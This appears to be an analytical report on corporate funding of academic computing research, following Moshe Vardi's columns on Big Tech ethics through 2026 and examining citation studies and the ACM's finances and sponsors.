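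Dietterich saw similar priorities as a reason not to worry. He wrote that academia, industry and government all want machine learning systems that generalise better and need less computing power, and that there is no issue of control where everyone agrees on the important questions. He also suggested that companies had hired so many professors that academics might be setting the companies' agenda. He attributed the citations to the size of corporate laboratories and the many outstanding researchers they employed.

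Researchers may have arrived at these priorities independently, or companies may have helped spread them by hiring and funding people who shared them. The agreement would be expected in either case, so it does not settle the matter.

Dietterich made an exception for research on the social effects of technology, such as how recommender systems change people's behaviour, or who gains and loses power when companies deploy AI on a huge scale. He wrote that academic research on these questions "must act as a counterweight" to industry's pursuit of profit. In his view, companies that pay for such work should have no role in its detailed direction, and researchers could set up advisory committees to criticise their plans and review their results. Researchers should also be prepared for the money to disappear, so he wanted steady funding from governments and foundations. This exception makes his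 disagreement with Jaźwińska narrower than it first seems. It would also cover research on the business model that Vardi objected to.

A larger and more recent study, *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch, Ruas and colleagues, 2025), gives a much lower figure for industry funding. It examined about 49,800 papers from ten leading AI conferences. Between 2018 and 2022, 10% of the papers acknowledged industry funding and 51% acknowledged public or non-profit funding. The industry share rose from 4% in 2016 to 11% in 2020, then fell to 9% in 2022.

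The gap between 80% and 10% comes largely from different definitions. Birhane and colleagues chose highly cited papers and counted authors' employers, while Gnewuch and colleagues relied on acknowledgements. The 10% is a minimum, because a paper by Google's own staff may acknowledge no outside funding and so count as unfunded, authors sometimes forget to mention support, and companies can help with computing power, data or access to models.

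The typical industry-funded paper was more influential, with a median of 86 citations, against 44 for papers with other funding and 10 for unfunded papers. The study's headline comparison is unreliable, however. It classed 12% of industry-funded papers as highly cited, against 4% of papers with other funding and 2% of unfunded ones. The classification appears to rest on the h-index, the largest number *h* for which *h* papers in a group have at least *h* citations each. This would give each group a different threshold, at 570 citations for industry-funded papers, 893 for papers with other funding and 380 for unfunded ones. The authors also reported a correlation of 0.133 between funding type and citations, and took it to mean that funding explains 13.3% of the variation. The share explained is the square of the correlation, which is less than 2%.

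The findings on insularity and topics are weaker still:

- Industry-funded papers cited one another about 2 percentage points more than the average for all papers, but papers in the other two groups favoured their own kind even more.
- Industry-funded papers directed 77% of their citations to ten fields, against 75% for papers with other funding and 72% for unfunded papers. The ten fields were the ones that industry-funded papers cited most, which tilts the comparison.
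- Papers with non-industry funding leaned more towards theory.

Companies may well prefer certain topics, but the study did not follow researchers over time, so it cannot show that anyone changed research topics to get company money. Its data also end in 2022, before the recent boom in commercial AI.

### Hiring and university budgets

"Less Cynical" also objected to the focus on conferences, arguing that technology companies spend a negligible amount on sponsorship compared with what they pay the researchers they hire, and that they sponsor conferences mainly to recruit them. This recruiting also benefits students, since most people with a doctorate in computer science do not get academic jobs. Of the 1,883 people who earned one in the United States in 2023, 870 went to industry, according to survey figures Vardi later quoted in Communications of the ACM.

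Companies have also hired professors. Gofman and Jin (2021) counted 211 AI professors who left their universities fully or partly between 2004 and 2018. Of these, 149 took jobs in industry and the rest founded companies. At universities where more tenured professors left, fewer of the students who graduated four to six years later founded AI companies. This is evidence that hiring can affect a university, but it concerns start-ups, not the topics or findings of research.

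The hiring objection is persuasive about where the money goes, but it does not make industry influence less likely, because a student who hopes to work at Google has a reason to choose a topic that Google values. It also means that a conference could turn away every sponsor without removing most of the companies' influence on the field. The objection does not answer Vardi's complaint about the Turing Award, which did not depend on the size of Google's gift.

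Across all fields, universities still get little of their research money from companies. NYU Tandon's *Harvard is asking corporations to fill its federal funding gap* puts the share at New York University at about 5%, but the share in computer science could be much higher. The university has partnerships with Meta, Google and Microsoft and is looking for more, as are other universities now that the Trump administration has cut many federal research grants. As they find more company money, they have more to lose by offending a company, and it becomes harder to find the steady public money that Dietterich wanted for research on technology's social effects.

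## Vardi's later columns, 2023 to 2026

Vardi spoke most directly about money in academic research in his March 2023 interview with Communications of the ACM. He said that computing was having "an incredibly hard time" coming to terms with its effects on society, and that the field could not easily turn its back on a successful industry. He noted that many of his students went to Silicon Valley, that many academics "get funded by" the companies there, and that "ACM is embedded with these companies". He added that people sometimes decide not to have a difficult conversation.

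In the 2022 column he had discussed the ACM's ties but not the researchers'. Now he discussed both, but his complaint was still about silence. He did not say that company money had changed anyone's findings or choice of topic. His only example, the listener's warning about funding, concerned what academics say in public. Counting funded papers and citations cannot reveal this kind of pressure, because researchers can publish sound work while keeping quiet about the companies that pay for it.

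### From companies to people

The same year, Vardi reused most of the 2022 column in his talk "How To Be An Ethical Technologist" and added the principle that "we should expect people to act ethically". He argued that it makes no sense to expect this of corporations, which pursue profit, or of machines, which people build.

This partly reconciles his earlier positions. In 2019 he had argued that only the law would restrain a profitable business, and in 2022 he had called that business unethical. Both can be true if companies have to be restrained by law and the people who work in them should be held to ethical standards. This distinction also fits the Code, which, as Konstan had pointed out, applies to professionals.

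On this principle, the officers and staff who accept Google's prize money are responsible for accepting it, and a professor who applies for a company grant is responsible for applying. Vardi drew neither conclusion in the talk, which he ended by repeating the opening of the Code. That passage is little help to technologists who reflect on their work and decide it does harm.

In July 2024 Communications of the ACM published his column "Is Computing a Discipline in Crisis?", which was mainly about AI. A survey of thousands of AI researchers had found deep concern about false information, manipulation of public opinion and economic inequality. Vardi searched the NeurIPS 2024 call for papers for the word "risk" and found only a warning that some submissions "risk being removed without consideration". He thought the field needed collective action but had nobody to organise it, because several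 societies run its conferences and the ACM had given up its role in AI years before.

Vardi saw "a deeper chasm" between academia and industry. He wrote that academic researchers are comfortable with the Code's requirement to support the public good, while industrial researchers typically work for companies that put profit first. He gave no evidence of what either group thinks of the Code. The two groups also overlap more than he allowed. He had said that companies fund many academics, and most of the professors whose histories the Abdallas could trace had some financial tie to a large company.

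Vardi wanted a professional society to act as "convenor and moderator" of a debate about the future of AI and to take up the work that CPSR had left. Norberto Patrignani, a former CPSR member who teaches computer ethics in Turin and sits on the ACM's Committee on Professional Ethics, replied that he was ready to help restart the group. A new CPSR would be free of the ACM's sponsors, but it would need money, which the original had struggled to find.

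### "I Was Wrong about the Ethics Crisis"

In January 2025, Vardi asked in *I Was Wrong about the Ethics Crisis* whether it is ethical to work for Big Tech. He still thought he had been right in his January 2019 column to call for laws and regulation, but wrong to dismiss the idea of an ethics crisis.

Vardi said that his anxiety about the harm done by computing had risen dramatically, and he listed the columns in which he had expressed it, including one in which he wrote that computing has blood on its hands. He had already called Big Tech's business model unethical in 2022, but his charge against the people who work for these companies was new.

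Vardi again took the opening of the Code as his standard. He did not think it required self-sacrifice, and he quoted the Talmud on balancing one's own interests against those of others. He granted Adam Smith's point that people who seek a profit can benefit society without intending to. But he saw no theoretical basis for believing that markets always have this effect, and he cited climate change as a market failure. As an extreme case, he wrote that tobacco companies surely do not support the public good and that most readers would agree it is unethical to work for them.

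Selling cigarettes is legal, so anyone who accepts the tobacco example accepts that a lawful job can be unethical, a possibility Vardi had set aside in 2019. The example does not show that Big Tech resembles tobacco, and Vardi did not claim that it does. He answered "It depends" to the question of whether it is ethical to work for Big Tech.

He examined only one company, Uber under its former chief executive, Travis Kalanick. He quoted Wired's report that Uber skirted regulations, shrugged off safety issues and had a workplace "rife with sexual harassment". He wrote that many employees did not know about Kalanick's conduct, but many did and stayed. A whistleblower did not leak the more than 124,000 company files to the Guardian until 2022.

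Uber is a weak example for Vardi's purpose. It is not one of the six companies he had counted as Big Tech six months earlier, and the faults he listed were mostly misconduct under one chief executive. Engineers at Google or Meta have a different problem, because Vardi objects to the lawful business that pays their salaries.

He then cited the writer Upton Sinclair's remark that a man will rarely grasp a point if "his salary depends on his not understanding it". Vardi believed that Big Tech workers were generally not asking themselves hard questions, and he concluded that computing did have an ethics crisis.

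He offered no survey or other evidence for this belief. The Google employees who protested after Gebru's departure certainly asked hard questions, though they may have been a minority. Vardi also did not mention that Sinclair's remark could apply to a professor whose laboratory runs on company grants, or to a society whose prizes do.

### Two replies from readers

One reader replied that it was unfair to blame individual workers for ethical failures that their companies perpetuate. The reader wrote that workers are often caught between their employer's expectations and their own values, and have few options. Other industries have similar problems, so the reader wanted Vardi to examine the systemic causes. The reader also objected to a 2022 talk in which, by the reader's account, Vardi concluded that workers with ethical concerns should simply go elsewhere.

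The column partly answers this objection. Vardi did not tell anyone to resign, and he continued to support regulation, which is a systemic remedy. But he based his claim of a crisis on the workers' failure to question themselves, and he did not discuss what they would lose by leaving or could achieve by staying. The objection has become stronger since then. By July 2026 Vardi was writing that technology companies were laying off developers by the tens of thousands, which makes it riskier to give up a job on principle.

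The other reply came from a reader who had worked at Google for 17 years and had recently moved to Meta. The reader had found jobs there that directly involved keeping users safe or obeying the law. These jobs were not glamorous or the easiest route to promotion, but the reader believed people could improve the companies from inside.

The reader also defended advertising. Billions of people like the services it pays for, and it supported penny newspapers in the 19th century and broadcasting in the 20th. The reader worried that attacks on online advertising would push more good information behind paywalls.

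"It depends" leaves room for jobs in safety and compliance, so Vardi might well approve of them. It is less clear that people in such jobs can change the business itself, since Gebru and Mitchell both worked on ethics inside Google and neither kept her job.

The defence of advertising is a more serious challenge because it gives a reason to think the business supports the public good. Newspapers and broadcasters sold advertisements without building a profile of each reader or viewer, so the history supports advertising more than it supports surveillance. But Vardi did not weigh the free services against the harm, and he had not done so in 2022 either. Communications of the ACM introduced one of his later columns, "Will AI Destroy the World Wide Web?", by saying that generative AI threatened "the stable business model on which the Web thrived". That model has largely been advertising, and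 the reader at Meta might have agreed that it was worth protecting.

### An appeal to Big Tech

Vardi wrote *Big Tech, You Need Academia. Speak Up!* a few months after the ethics column, asking the same companies for help. The Trump administration was reportedly considering cutting the NSF's annual budget from about $9 billion to $3 billion or $4 billion. Vardi argued that computing research was already short of money because the faculty of research-intensive departments had grown by about 60% since 2010, while the NSF's budget seemed to have stagnated after adjusting for inflation.

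He quoted the Computing Research Association (CRA) as saying that the NSF funds nearly 80% of fundamental computing research at American institutions. The CRA represents academic departments and research laboratories, and was arguing against the cuts. If its figure is a share of federal support, as such figures often are, it excludes company grants. Vardi also compared the NSF's computing directorate, the field's main public funder, which has about $1 billion a year, with DeepMind, which has about $2 billion. The two budgets are not quite alike, because DeepMind has to pay for its own staff and computers out of its budget.

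Vardi told the companies that they depend on academic research more than they might think. Industry now leads generative AI, but its work builds on 70 years of academic research on neural computing. He cited a diagram of eight technologies worth more than $1 billion each, of which only relational databases clearly began in industrial research. Companies also hire many of the people universities train, and two doctoral students founded Google.

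Vardi could consistently call companies unethical and ask them to speak up for universities, because he was asking them to defend public money, not to give more of their own. Public money is the main alternative to theirs, so if the NSF shrinks, professors will need company grants more. His criticism of the companies is therefore a reason to defend the agency, although he did not make that connection. He presented universities as suppliers of ideas and employees to industry. He did not mention that publicly funded researchers can study a company without fear of losing its grant, an argument that would probably not have persuaded chief executives.

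However, if the companies did help to save the NSF's budget, academics would owe them a political favour and might be slower to support the regulation Vardi wants. A reader in the Netherlands thought Vardi's appeal was pointless because the administration was not acting on the kind of reasoning he was trying to correct.

By November, Vardi (2025) had answered the question in the title of his July 2024 column with *Computing Is Indeed a Discipline in Crisis*. The crisis he described was now mostly about money and jobs. Industry dominated the field, federal research funding was shrinking, fewer international students were enrolling and graduates had worse prospects. He compared the situation to earlier cycles of speculation and collapse in computing. In 2022 one could ask whether professors should accept company money, but if federal funding keeps shrinking, some will have few other sources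 of funding.

### July 2026

"Whither Computing?", Vardi's column, appeared in the July 2026 issue of Communications of the ACM. He had recently met 20 doctoral students who wondered whether they had been right to choose computer science. They knew that research grants paid their stipends, and they expected falling undergraduate enrolment to mean fewer teaching posts. AI coding tools were making senior developers more productive, while the junior jobs in which people learn the trade were disappearing.

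Vardi compared this to the "Image Crisis" of the early 2000s, when the dot-com crash and fear of offshoring drove students away. People doubted the profession's prospects then, but he wrote that they now see the industry as "evil". He asked the ACM's next leaders for "a deep conversation" about what it means to advance computing as a science and profession. His model was the task force behind the ACM's 2006 offshoring study, which he thought had made an impact. He did not mention his own later task force on social responsibility.

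He did not mention sponsors, surveillance capitalism or the Code either. In 2020 he had wanted the society's statement of purpose to include the words "for the public good", but now he accepted its motto without them. He proposed a conversation about education, research, the profession and the ACM itself, which could include company money, but he did not ask for that to be discussed.

James Larus's editorial, "Wither ACM? Publish and Perish?", in the same issue gives some reason to doubt that the ACM could lead such a conversation. Its membership had been static through three decades of explosive growth in computing, he wrote, and it rarely took positions on important topics. He had not seen its name in the recent debates about AI. He argued that it had become a publisher, since memberships brought in $1.4 million of its "total revenue of $25.2M" in 2024 and the Digital Library $19.3 million,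 or 77%.

### Where the ACM's money comes from

The $25.2 million is the ACM's publication revenue, not its total revenue. Larus took his figures from Communications of the ACM's *ACM Publications Finances for 2023 and 2024*, which covers only publishing. Bowman (2025) correctly gives the same sum as publication revenue in *Are the ACM's profits supporting its mission yet?* The ACM's total revenue was $88.3 million in the year to June 2024, according to the tax filings in ProPublica's *Association For Computing Machinery Inc*.

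The Digital Library therefore provides about 22% of the ACM's revenue, allowing for slightly different accounting years. Conferences brought in $43.2 million, or about half. Larus's membership figure also looks incomplete. It comes to less than $14 for each of the 103,009 members Crick reports, but even students normally pay $42. The figure is probably only the part of dues that the ACM credits to publishing.

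Larus's figures do not support his claim that the ACM would be "out of business" without publishing. Bowman calculates that publishing lost about $3.6 million in 2024. The ACM's conferences might still suffer if researchers could no longer publish their papers through them. Larus did call the ACM a conference organiser as well as a publisher, and he may be right about its priorities.

Neither Larus nor the tax filings give the share of revenue that comes from companies. The nearest figure in the filings is for contributions, which include gifts and grants from any source:

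| Year to June | Total revenue | Contributions | Contributions as share of revenue | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $66.0 million | $8.3 million | 12.5% | $9.4 million |
| 2023 | $91.1 million | $10.2 million | 11.2% | $12.2 million |
| 2024 | $88.3 million | $8.3 million | 9.5% | $0.4 million |

Companies gave only part of the $8.3 million in 2024, but they also pay for things the ACM counts under other categories, such as advertising and their employees' conference fees, so their total share could be above or below 9.5%.

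Gifts are a small part of the ACM's revenue but matter more to its surplus. *The ACM's Reserves Enable Its Mission*, the society's 2024 reply to Bowman in *Communications of the ACM*, explained that conferences appear to make no surplus in the filings because sponsorships and donations are listed separately. With that money included, conferences have historically produced as much as half of the annual surplus. Without contributions, the ACM would have run a deficit of about $8 million in the year to June 2024 unless it had spent less.

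Without gifts, the ACM would have spent less, since some gifts pay for particular things. Microsoft Research, for example, funds a $25,000 mentoring prize (ACM, 2025). The ACM also had savings to draw on, with net assets of $182 million in June 2024.

The ACM would object that it cannot spend most of this freely. In its reply to Bowman, it said the unrestricted general fund was 6.3% of operating funds for the 2025 financial year, and it projected a loss of $25 million to $30 million in library subscriptions over five years as it moved to open access. But Bowman found that from 2023 to 2024, income from open-access agreements rose by $7.6 million and subscription income fell by the same amount. The society already puts some of its surplus into its awards fund, alongside money from industry. On these figures, it could pay for the Turing prize on its own.

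### New leaders and an AI summit

Lance Fortnow, a theoretical computer scientist, responded to Larus and Vardi on his blog, Computational Complexity, that the ACM had not been a true professional society for a long time. It holds no annual meeting for the whole field, and it shares its role with bodies such as the CRA, which leads on research and brings department chairs together. He thought this had worked well while computing grew, but AI was now making the field rethink how it does research, publishes and teaches. If Fortnow is right, the CRA may be a better host for a debate about who pays for research, though the ACM would still have to answer for its own sponsors.

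Elisa Bertino began a two-year term as ACM president on 1 July 2026. According to Purdue University's *Elisa Bertino elected as ACM President*, she has worked on data security for more than four decades, including on technologies that protect privacy, so she knows the technical side of Vardi's complaint about personal data. Later that month, ACM (2026) announced that Alison Derbenwick Miller, a long-standing ACM volunteer, would become chief executive on 3 August. She had spent three decades at Oracle and expanded a university research programme to 840 institutions, according to Compare the Cloud's *ACM Names Alison Derbenwick Miller as CEO*. She therefore has long experience on the company side of the relationship Vardi wanted the ACM to discuss.

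The ACM scheduled its first AI Leadership Summit for the end of August in Atlanta. Bertino co-chaired the organising committee, according to Georgia Tech's *Atlanta Tech Community Invited to Help Shape the Future of AI*. The ACM's *Sponsorship Levels* page offered packages from $5,000 to $25,000 and above, with free registrations and publicity. The page shows that the ACM was willing to accept company money, but it named no sponsors, so it doesn't show whether any company paid.

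ACM's *Program at a Glance* listed sessions on subjects including governance, the workforce and scientific discovery. A fuller version from late July, posted on the personal website wal.sh as *ACM AI Leadership Summit 2026* (2026), included a panel of three university speakers on the future of computer science, which was close to the question Vardi had asked that month. Another panel, on AI products and the workforce, had two moderators and three speakers, all from Accenture, Cisco, Google DeepMind or Microsoft. Four of the five speakers on responsible and ethical AI came from universities and the fifth from Google. Any of them could have brought up the ACM's sponsors or research funding, but the organisers listed no session on either.
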